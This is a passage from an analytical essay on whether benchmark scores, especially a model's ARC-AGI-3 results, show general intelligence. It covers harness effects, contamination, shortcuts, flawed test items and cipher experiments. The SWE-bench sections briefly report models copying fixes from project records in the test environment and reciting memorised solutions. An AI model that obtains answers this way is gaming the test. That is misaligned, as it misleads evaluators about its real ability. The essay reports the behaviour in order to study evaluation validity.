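Live Science describes the adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says it uses documented features any developer can call. Both can be true, since OpenAI's customers can use the features with its models, but a rival laboratory can't use them with its own. Chollet's rule depends on whether customers have access, so the adapter appears to pass.

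Other set-ups are harder to classify. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built, and whether that counts depends on how much Nvidia tailored the harness to these games. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from one of its early testing partners that let the model write and run code. ARC Prize treats that run as a result for the model and its tools together, because the people it tested had no code interpreter or notepad.

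### What Astra's two scores show

The best score under the Standard harness was 62.7%, for $26,098. With the adapter, Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817. Sol had scored 7.8% without the adapter, so the comparable score is 62.7%, which is still an eightfold improvement in two months. OpenAI advertised the 99.9%, and many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%, including TNW's launch coverage, as TNW acknowledges.

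Astra's 99.9% depended on both the model and the harness, though TNW's headline attributes it to the harness instead of the model. The harness's memory accounts for the difference between Astra's two scores, but the same kind of memory took Sol, an older model, only to 38.3%, and on easier games.

Reasoning effort affected Astra's scores much less when the adapter gave it memory. Under the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across the six effort levels. Under the adapter, they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and even the run with effort set to "none" beat the best Standard run by 34 points. In the games that Astra solved under both harnesses at the same effort level, ARC Prize found that it was about 3.7 times faster with the adapter and used 49% fewer tokens. Much of Astra's reasoning in the Standard runs may therefore have repeated work it had already done.

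OpenAI also changed the advertised figure shortly before the launch, from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists to above 99% in the published post. It probably replaced one genuine result with a better one, although the change looks suspicious beside the other numbers OpenAI revised that week. ARC Prize's table lists Astra at 98.6% at the highest effort level and 99.9% at a lower one. Picking the best of six runs inflates a score, but the worst of the six here was 96.7%.

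The Standard harness is better for ranking models because they all face the same conditions, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since ARC Prize didn't make its human players forget their thoughts after every move. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, which Astra can't yet do. That's a reasonable requirement for a system that is supposed to manage its own notes, but managing notes is a separate ability from learning an unfamiliar game.

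### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize hadn't selected for skill at puzzles. It leaves out those who failed to complete a level.

Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. They thought that even a model that solved a game would need much more exploration than a person. They now say this remains true only of brute-force approaches. Leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to use about as few actions as people do.

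Astra wasted fewer moves than people did, which is stronger evidence than its score alone. Someone who thinks that models only search blindly or fill in stored templates would expect them to waste many moves in games with unfamiliar rules, and ARC Prize had built its scoring around that expectation. A skeptic can still say that Astra had practised on similar games beforehand, but it is no longer plausible that it succeeded by trial and error during the test.

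Astra's 99.9% run, however, cost about 19 times as much per game as a successful human tester. The run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games in the secret set, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they finished it. Chollet's measure ignores running costs, so this doesn't count against his condition, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether such learning is practical yet.

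### How the skeptics and OpenAI responded

In spring 2026, Chollet said that rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, and he accepted it as such when it came. Latent Space summarises posts in which he said that models had saturated the test about twice as fast as he expected, and that going from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months suggested rapid progress in AI's ability to act on its own. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also brought his AGI forecast forward. He had already cut it from ten years to five in August 2025.

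Chollet still has doubts about bigger models as such. In the abstract of his 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. ARC Prize had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, who called it a meaningful step change in solving novel environments and in how efficiently the model learns to do so. Kamradt's praise is compatible with Knoop's caution, which *GPT-6 Astra* doesn't include.

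On Physics Forums, gleem quotes Marcus's first reaction, which was that multiple reports suggest "a genuine advance". Marcus found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product built symbolic models of the games, because he had argued for that approach for nearly a decade. He still didn't think Astra had completed more than one or two of his ten tasks.

Some commentators in Latent Space's summary suspected that the harness had produced the results or that companies could train for the test. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation. In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported the same two scores for Astra.

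Chollet changed his stated view after o3 and again after Astra, so it would be unfair to treat ARC-AGI-4 as proof that ARC Prize will never be satisfied. If he says before ARC-AGI-4 comes out what a high score on it would mean, that would avoid another argument like the one about what ARC-AGI-1 was for.

### Did the models meet Chollet's 2024 condition?

The table compares the results with each part of the condition and with Chollet's separate remarks about 80% on ARC and rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3.

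| Part of the criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts on the fly | Astra works out the rules and goals of secret games while playing | Met, for small games |
| Learns efficiently | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels | Met under the Provider Adapter |
| Critical mass of cases | 55 secret games with at least six levels each | Met in quantity, not in variety |
| Tasks truly novel to the model | The games are secret, but so is the training data | Cannot be checked |
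| 80% on ARC | 87.5% for o3 | Met |
| No training that anticipates the test | OpenAI trained o3 on the public set; later models' training is secret | Not met by o3 on a strict reading; cannot be checked for later models |
| Rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Under 1% to 99.9% in six months | Met, and Chollet agreed |

Whether Astra met the condition on variety is debatable, because Chollet never said how many kinds of task he wanted. Astra solved at least 330 levels, or very nearly all of them. That would be plenty if the levels were a random sample of the unfamiliar tasks people face, but they are all small, rule-bound games. A few dozen successes across laboratory work, practical repairs and unfamiliar software would satisfy the intent of the condition better than another 300 levels.

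The secret training data is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI was experimenting with the public games by July, five weeks before it released Astra. It knew the test well, though that doesn't show that it trained Astra on imitations of the games. According to a post in Latent Space, Astra became Pokémon champion in about 18 hours, while Sol needed nearly 97. This makes it less likely that Astra had improved only at ARC's games, but Pokémon is famous and has many written guides, so the result is weak evidence of how Astra would do on novel tasks.

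The company's secrecy about training makes a high score weaker evidence, as the invented probabilities from the earlier calculation illustrate. There, a high score without targeted training raised the probability that a system adapts to novel tasks from 20% to 75%. Now suppose there is an even chance that the company trained the model on similar tasks. An adaptable system would score high with a probability of 0.9 after such training and 0.6 without it, which averages 0.75. A system with only stored patterns would score high with a probability of 0.6 after such training and 0.05 without it, which averages 0.325. The likelihood ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.325, or about 2.3, so a high score raises the probability from 20% to only 37%.

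That is probably too low for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize gave most of its secret games different mechanics from the public ones, so practice on imitations should be less help to a system that relies on stored patterns. If practice gives such a system a 0.3 chance of a high score instead of 0.6, the result is 52%. A skeptic who began at 20% should therefore raise their estimate substantially after Astra's result, even if they suspect OpenAI of training for the test. They should raise it to 75% only if OpenAI shows outsiders what Astra practised on.

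## What else could explain a high benchmark score?

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI trained Astra on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, and most high scores raise similar doubts. A model may score well because it generalises, but it may also have seen the answers, practised on imitations of the test or found a shortcut in the test items. The harness may have helped it, the scoring may be wrong, or the developer may have published only its best results. Testers can often tell these explanations apart because they predict different results.

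| Explanation | What it predicts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The score falls on new items of the same kind | Write a fresh copy of the test |
| Targeted training | The score holds on new items but falls when the format or method changes | Change the format and keep the ability the same |
| Shortcuts | The score falls when a misleading clue appears, or holds when essential information is missing | Alter the items |
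| Help from the harness | Other models gain from the same harness | Run several models in several harnesses |
| Faulty items | Correct answers fail or wrong answers pass | Have experts inspect the items, including those that models passed |
| Selective reporting | The unpublished results are worse | Fix the tests and the number of runs beforehand, then publish everything |

### Recited answers

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the training data. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI looked for it in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, by commissioning GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty. People wrote the problems without help from AI. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, and the models most likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to drop further. Contamination had inflated some scores,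 but the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets, so it couldn't explain their high scores.

A lower score on a fresh copy of a test can also mean the new problems are harder. Testers can check this with a model whose training ended before the original test came out. Suppose such a model scores 62% on the old test and 60% on the new one, while a later model scores 90% and 78%. If the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by two points, contamination probably explains the other ten points of the later model's drop.

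The evidence on newer models comes mostly from coding. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before people fixed it. It passes if its fix satisfies tests it isn't shown. The projects and the human fixes are public, so a model may have trained on them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for signs that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had seen the benchmark's tasks or solutions in training. For each task, GPT-5 spent 15 turns trying to get the model to reveal details of the human-written fix. Because GPT-5 had been given the fix, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced some of the fixes or task descriptions. In one case, Gemini was given only a task's ID and recited details of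 its description and fix, including line numbers.

A model that can recite an answer might have solved the task anyway, so stronger evidence of memorization is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so memory could have added about six points to the model's score. It may also have helped on the ordinary tasks, where a correct solution doesn't distinguish memory from skill. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it in training. That's plausible, but OpenAI didn't measure the effect by running the models on a fresh version of the benchmark.

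Testing a system with no prior training data also avoids contamination altogether. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a tiny network that starts from random weights for each ARC puzzle and learns only from that puzzle. It solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Its designers may have built useful assumptions about grids into the network, but it can't have memorised any answers.

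### Practice on imitations

Targeted training is harder to detect than contamination, because a model trained on imitations of a test's questions should also do well on a fresh version of the test. Chollet and colleagues suspected that such training was behind the high scores on the first two ARC tests, and they found a clue in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Their harness presents the puzzles as numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

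The model had evidently learned about ARC during training, but it might have practised on thousands of puzzles or just read documents that describe the format. Practice doesn't guarantee success. NVARC, the winning entry in the 2025 ARC competition, relied heavily on generated puzzles and still solved only 24% of the private set. But its computing cost just $0.20 per puzzle, so it's a poor guide to what a large company could achieve with the same approach.

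ARC-AGI-3 differed from the earlier tests in too many ways to show how much such practice had helped. A tester could instead change one thing at a time, such as by shuffling the number codes so that 3 no longer stands for green, or by presenting the same rule with strings of letters. A model that works out rules from the examples should score only slightly lower, while the score of a model that relies on its familiarity with ARC should fall further.

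### Tricks in the items

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers for an unintended reason. In 2024, researchers at Apple looked for shortcuts with GSM-Symbolic, a set of templates made from 100 GSM8K problems. They filled each template with different names and numbers to make 50 versions. The models' scores varied between versions and were usually lower than on the original problems.

The researchers then added irrelevant remarks. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 because the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five. They had probably learned that every number in a school problem is needed for the answer. Remarks like this cut accuracy by 17.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview and by over 65 for the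 worst-affected model. Schoolchildren make the same mistake, so a fair comparison between models and people would give people the altered problems too.

*MATH-Perturb*, from early 2025, altered problems in a more demanding way. It rewrote each of 279 hard competition problems twice, once so that the original method still worked and once so that it didn't. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points on the problems that needed a new method, and models sometimes applied the old method anyway. This is closer to a test of novelty, although the rewritten problems may also be harder for people. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the scores don't show how Astra would do, but testers could use the same design on any new model.

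Testers can also remove information that a solver should need. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing. If a model answers questions about a scan equally well without the scan, the questions don't test whether it can read one.

Sometimes a model can find the answers in the test environment. Artificial Analysis dropped a newer coding test, SWE-bench Pro, from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Copying a fix is a different skill from working one out, though a resourceful programmer might also look there. Testers can delete the records that contain the solutions and run the models again to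 see how much their scores fall.

### Help from the harness

Poetiq, an AI company, built a harness that makes a model check and refine its answers repeatedly. The harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Chollet and colleagues verified this result and add that Poetiq reported similar gains for Claude Opus 4.5.

Since the model's weights stayed the same, the extra 23 points came from the harness and the additional computation, but the harness still needed a capable model. To separate the two contributions, testers need to run a strong and a weak model both with and without the harness. If the harness lifts the weak model nearly as high as the strong one, the harness is mainly responsible for the high score. Chollet and colleagues also found that the refinement harnesses they had seen so far were domain-specific, so a fair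 test of a harness would include tasks its builders hadn't seen when they designed it.

### When the test is wrong

A faulty test can make models look worse than they are, as well as better. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

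In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One test tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't requested. For example, one description covered a single problem with a function, but the tests also covered two other problems that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

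About 82 of the 500 tasks had such flaws. A model that solved every other task but none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but it was approaching the highest score that the test fairly allowed. A skeptic could easily have mistaken the slow rise for evidence that the models themselves were reaching a limit.

Because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, this audit was unlikely to find tasks that let wrong solutions pass. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for both kinds of fault in the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement in February 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer study. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249. For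 9.4% of the whole benchmark, the engineers thought the main fault was that the tests checked too little to catch an incomplete fix.

The best score on this benchmark was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. About 69 of the broken tasks were faulty mainly because their tests were too lax. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other main faults. On these, it may have guessed an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or remembered or copied the human solution. The agents counted fewer broken tasks, which lowers the two minimums from 105 and 36 to 56 and 26.

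The faults don't explain all the progress. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 57 points. Even if the models had gone from failing every broken task to passing every one, that would account for only 34 points. At least 23 points came from tasks the engineers hadn't judged broken, although contamination could have raised scores on those tasks too.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The company competes on coding scores, so it has an interest in which tests people use. But it describes the defects without reference to which models passed, and anyone can check whether a test requires a function name that the task doesn't mention.

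Mathematics tests have faults as well. In June 2026, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The update reduced Tier 4, the hardest tier, from 50 problems to 43. A near-perfect score is suspicious when the answer key contains mistakes, because a solver who matches a wrong answer has either made the same mistake as whoever wrote the key or seen the key. Astra's 97.6% is easier to trust because it comes from the corrected set.

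### Results that nobody published

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, mostly in the developers' own reports, and found only 246 of the 546 possible scores. Many are missing because the benchmark didn't exist when the model came out, or because developers stop reporting old tests once most models do well on them. But a reader can't tell which scores are missing for these reasons and which ones a developer preferred not to publish.

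Selective reporting can make a model look better than its rivals even if every published score is accurate. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on 12 benchmarks, and each comparison is effectively a coin toss. The model has a 98% chance of winning at least three, and a chart showing only those wins would look impressive. An independent tester could prevent this by choosing the benchmarks beforehand, running both models on all 12 and publishing the losses as well as the wins.

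### Does the test measure the ability?

If a score passes all these checks, it shows that the model can do tasks like those in the test. The test also needs construct validity, meaning that its scores reflect the ability people want to measure. Showing that a reasoning test has construct validity requires a theory of what reasoning involves.

Kalaitzidis recommends stating the claim before designing the test. The tester names the ability, explains the theory behind it and works out what a system would need in order to have it. Kalaitzidis worries that developers will otherwise improve whatever the benchmark measures, until people define the ability by the benchmark.

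His objection to using learning speed as a measure is serious for the claim that a system corrects itself through feedback, but much less so for Chollet's notion of intelligence, which concerns efficiency.

A more practical approach is to ask what else the score should predict. If SWE-bench measures skill at software engineering, a model that gains ten points should also do better on engineering work that someone else chose. For new tests, OpenAI favours the approach of GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. Experts write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers judge each solution as a whole. This is expensive, but a reviewer can accept a good solution that the task's author hadn't thought of.

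### Do correlated scores show a general ability?

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor, g, contributes to performance on all of them. Krakauer looked for an equivalent in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests.

He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, this combination accounts for the following share:

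Share = [1 + (K − 1) × r] ÷ K

A single factor explains 20% of the variation in scores if five tests are unrelated, and 100% if they are perfectly correlated. Krakauer had complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and advanced science. One factor explained 90% of the variation, compared with 40% to 60% in typical studies of people.

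Part of this is because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over time, the average correlation was 0.71. The formula then gives (1 + 4 × 0.71) ÷ 5, or 77%, which matches his result. So a model that is good for its date on one benchmark still tends to be good on the others. The pattern has exceptions outside the five benchmarks. For instance, the programming test had a correlation of only 0.04 with a harder test of general knowledge.

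High correlations between the five benchmarks don't show that the models share an ability to adapt to novel tasks. A model with a larger store of facts and methods would also do better on all five, so both sides of the generalisation dispute should expect high correlations. Krakauer notes that Ilić and Gignac, who studied 591 models, found a similar general factor and interpreted it as achievement, not intelligence. Correlations also only compare models with one another, so they could be high even if all the models were bad at everything, as long as some were consistently less bad.

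The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a drop in the general factor's share, from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released in the following six months. He attributes it to companies starting to specialise their models, but each figure rests on only seven models. The drop could also have occurred because scores bunch together as models approach full marks on a test, which can weaken its correlation with other tests. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so the models had not become less capable.

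For models released from September 2024 onward, Krakauer reports a share of 64% on four of the benchmarks. This figure comes from only four models, and he acknowledges that he can't test whether a second factor has emerged, so his data are weak evidence that AI is moving away from generality.

Adding a test of novel tasks to the set would be more informative. If the general factor predicted success on that test among models of the same date, that would suggest the factor captures more than stored knowledge. Dhar and colleagues found a mismatch between ARC scores and users' preferences, which gives some reason for doubt, but users also reward style and helpfulness.

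### The exchange in Nature

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a bolder argument from breadth to intelligence in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, and conclude that it does. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, including passing a Turing test, where a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. The second is expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discoveries, which hardly anyone makes. Chen and colleagues believe that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on no better evidence.

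Models shouldn't be held to standards that no person could meet. They make things up, but people have false memories, and nobody has mastered every subject. Still, equal performance doesn't establish equal ability, because the same result can be stronger evidence about a person than about a model. Suppose a person with strong general ability has a 50% chance of passing hard exams in law, medicine and physics, and a person without it has a 1% chance, since hardly anyone has time to memorise enough of all three. A pass is then 50 times as likely with general ability as without it. For a model trained on much of the written record, the probabilities might be 90% and 60%, which makes a pass only 1.5 times as likely with general ability. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone can apply the same standard to both and reach different conclusions.

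Johnson reports that judges in a 2025 Turing test study took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. Since those humans had human intelligence by definition, the test must have measured something else, such as how human a conversation seems to a judge.

In a short reply in Nature and a longer version online, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that developers can train for them, and that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. All of this is true, so high scores don't prove general intelligence. But they can still be evidence of it, especially when a model does well on many kinds of test.

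They go too far when they write that behavioural similarity alone gives "no insight" into whether the underlying processes support general intelligence. One of their examples is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they hadn't seen before. They point out that this doesn't imply abstract thought. But researchers could explore the limits of what the pigeons had learned by changing the photographs and seeing how the pigeons responded, just as the Apple researchers learned about language models by adding an irrelevant detail about small kiwis to a maths problem.

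Another of their examples is more damaging to Chen and colleagues. People and models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hedge or withhold judgement while models stayed confident. A test that scores only the final rating would miss this difference, which matters to anyone who relies on the model's judgement. But the difference is in how they handle uncertainty, so it is weak evidence about whether models can learn something new.

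Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite two studies from 2023 of the tasks AI could perform, too early to cover the models of 2026. They also cite a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, a measure of economic efficiency, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That gain depends on AI's cost and how quickly firms adopt it, as well as on what AI can do.

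Both sides' cases look weaker after later tests. The month after Chen and colleagues published, the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, which is hard to reconcile with human-level flexibility even if the harness partly caused the low scores. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had written that flexibility and generality "remain elusive", but by September Astra was learning ARC's unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most of the people who finished them.

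## Does it matter how a system reaches its answers?

Chen and colleagues credit models with human-level intelligence based on what the models can do, and their critics answer that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. Philosophers were debating this decades before large language models existed. Outcome evidence, such as test scores or solved problems, shows what a system achieves, while process evidence shows how it does so. Two systems with the same score may do equally well on new tasks, or one may fail badly, and we can sometimes use process evidence to predict which.

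### Turing's judge and Block's table

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of performance, now known as the Turing test. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) contrasts this with John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which disputes that a system must understand symbols to handle them successfully. But a machine could lack understanding in Searle's sense and still generalise, so his argument doesn't settle whether scaling can lead to AGI.

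Ned Block's 1981 argument is more relevant. He imagined a machine whose builders have written down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line. It would pass Turing's test without working anything out. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not only on the behaviour itself.

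The usual reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If a conversation lasts 100 words and only ten words would be sensible at each point, there are 10^100 possible conversations, but only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A real machine that converses well has far less storage than the table would need, so it has to produce many replies from a smaller stock of rules and parts. Success over a broad range is therefore evidence about how a system reaches its answers. Block's table is a poor model of any actual system, though this doesn't refute his point, which was about what is possible in principle.

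For language models, the reply rules out pure lookup, which few skeptics think the models use anyway. A model could still combine memorised answers to common questions, templates for similar ones and rules of thumb that work over a limited range. Such a system could fit on real hardware and pass a broad test, then fail on cases its rules don't cover.

### When process evidence should change a prediction

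Kalaitzidis argues that a system with real adaptive ability and one that only approximates it can look identical under a benchmark's conditions and diverge only outside them. This suggests that evidence about how a system reaches its answers matters to a forecaster only if the possible processes would give different answers in cases we care about. If nobody has tested those cases yet, the evidence should change what we predict for them.

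Researchers can get evidence of how a system reaches its answers from four sources. Its training history shows what it could have stored or practised. Its errors can reveal its method, just as a pupil who writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has evidently added the numerators and the denominators. Its written reasoning may describe the method. Researchers can also change some of the numbers inside the model while it runs and see how the answer changes.

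Upreti and colleagues suggest provoking informative errors. For example, a tester could make a software tool return different kinds of error and see whether the AI system changes its strategy or repeats the same request. They expect systems with equal scores to respond differently and later fail at different kinds of work, but they haven't yet run the experiment.

### What simple ciphers reveal

A single method, counting along the alphabet, solves all 25 possible shifts of a Caesar cipher (also called a shift cipher), but some shifts appear in text much more often than others. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, and tutorials favour one and three. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, point out that this separates how hard a task is from how common it is. Different processes therefore predict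 different results:

| How the model decodes | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| General method, applied reliably | High at every shift |
| General method, with slips | Lower at every shift, perhaps falling as the shift grows |
| Stored cases | High at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and very low elsewhere |

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each alphabet shift, giving it the shift and an example. It decoded 82% of the sentences at a shift of one, 76% at three and about half at 13, but only 2% at two and less than 3% at each remaining shift. Anyone who can count one or three places along the alphabet can also count two, so this is strong evidence that GPT-4 relied on stored cases.

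McCoy and colleagues had predicted the pattern from the model's training history. They compare this with expecting a bird that hides thousands of seeds a year to have a good spatial memory, which experiments confirm. Likewise, a model that learned by predicting internet text should do best at tasks that are common in that text. They couldn't inspect OpenAI's training data, so they counted examples in a public collection of web pages. The counts didn't perfectly match GPT-4's performance. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in that collection, but GPT-4 did better at shifts of one and three.

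Training history alone can't show which process a model learned, because a model might pick up the general rule from a few common cases. GPT-4's errors provide more evidence. When it tried to decode a message whose letters had each been shifted eight places in the alphabet, it produced "Say what you, think and then be silent." The correct answer was "But this time, there may also be another reason." Someone who miscounted letters would write gibberish, but GPT-4 wrote mostly fluent English unrelated to the message.

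The model was also biased towards probable text when the shift was familiar. At a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable strings of words. To see how this can happen, suppose the letters favour the correct sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 100 times as probable in ordinary text. A solver that weighs both puts the odds at 20 to 100, which gives the correct sentence about a 17% chance. A solver that was certain of its decoding would ignore how common each sentence is.

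GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but 32% in reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions far less often. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often for numbers, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending lists and 80% on descending ones, so it wasn't generally bad at sorting in reverse.

The difference between the two processes matters a lot in practice. A tester who tried only shifts of one, three and 13 would have measured about 70% accuracy, while one who tried all 25 shifts equally often would have measured at most 11%.

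Later models did better at unfamiliar shifts. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o in December 2024, using 25 texts for each result:

| GPT-4o's task | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode real words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decode nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encode real words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encode nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

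GPT-4o wrote out each letter's replacement when it decoded a text but not when it encoded one. It could often handle a shift of nine when it wrote out these steps, though Chollet had said in June of that year that language models could not. Without the steps, it succeeded only at the familiar shift of three, and then mostly with real words. Musawi and Lu think it had memorised the encoded forms of common words, which would explain why a shift of three was no easier than the others when the words were nonsense. But memorisation may not explain the whole gap between real and nonsense words, since anyone who decodes a real word can also notice and correct a wrong letter.

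A model can write out a rule correctly and still fail to apply it. When Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o for a table of letter replacements followed by the answer, nearly all of its tables were correct, but it got only 10% of the real-word texts right at a shift of six and 2% at a shift of nine.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, looked more like a system that applies a general method and sometimes makes mistakes. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that when the answer was an ordinary sentence, the model did about as well at decoding ciphers with the rare shift of 12 as with a shift of 13. It did worse with the rare shift only when the answer was less probable. Its accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable, so the influence of text prediction had weakened but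 not disappeared.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that automatically generated instructions helped most at uncommon shifts and also improved weaker reasoning models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. GPT-4o did worse with these instructions, often because it put S and T in the wrong places in the alphabet. It seems to have been applying a general method with the wrong letter positions, since a solver that recalled stored sentences would have no reason to keep getting the same two letters wrong.

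GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 only at the common shifts, which fits Chollet's skeptical claim that GPT-4 had more skills but generalised no further. Models succeeded at rare shifts when they wrote out their steps and when developers trained them to reason, as the broad version of the scaling view would predict. Testers could extend the experiment to current models by using a made-up alphabet. Musawi and Lu note that this would work if the prompt supplied the alphabet.

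### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell's group has tested whether models take shortcuts on ConceptARC, her collection of grid puzzles grouped by concept. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4 scored far below people. By 2025, the best model matched people's scores when it received the grids as numbers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, therefore also asked the models to state their rules, and judged by hand whether each rule used the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind.

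| Solver | Puzzles solved | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% |
| People | 73.0% | About 7% |

In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the number for their colour, and remove the first two. The rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude looked for the rarest numbers and chose the second smallest, which happened to be correct. Both rules depend on arbitrary colour codes, so a tester could break them by renumbering the colours, which wouldn't change the puzzle for a person. Beger and colleagues say their preliminary experiments suggest that models also depend on the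 usual number codes in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

The scores could also mislead in the opposite direction, by understating how often the models grasped the concepts. When the models received the puzzles as images, o3 solved 29% but stated the intended rule for 40%, and Gemini solved 6% but stated the intended rule for 24%.

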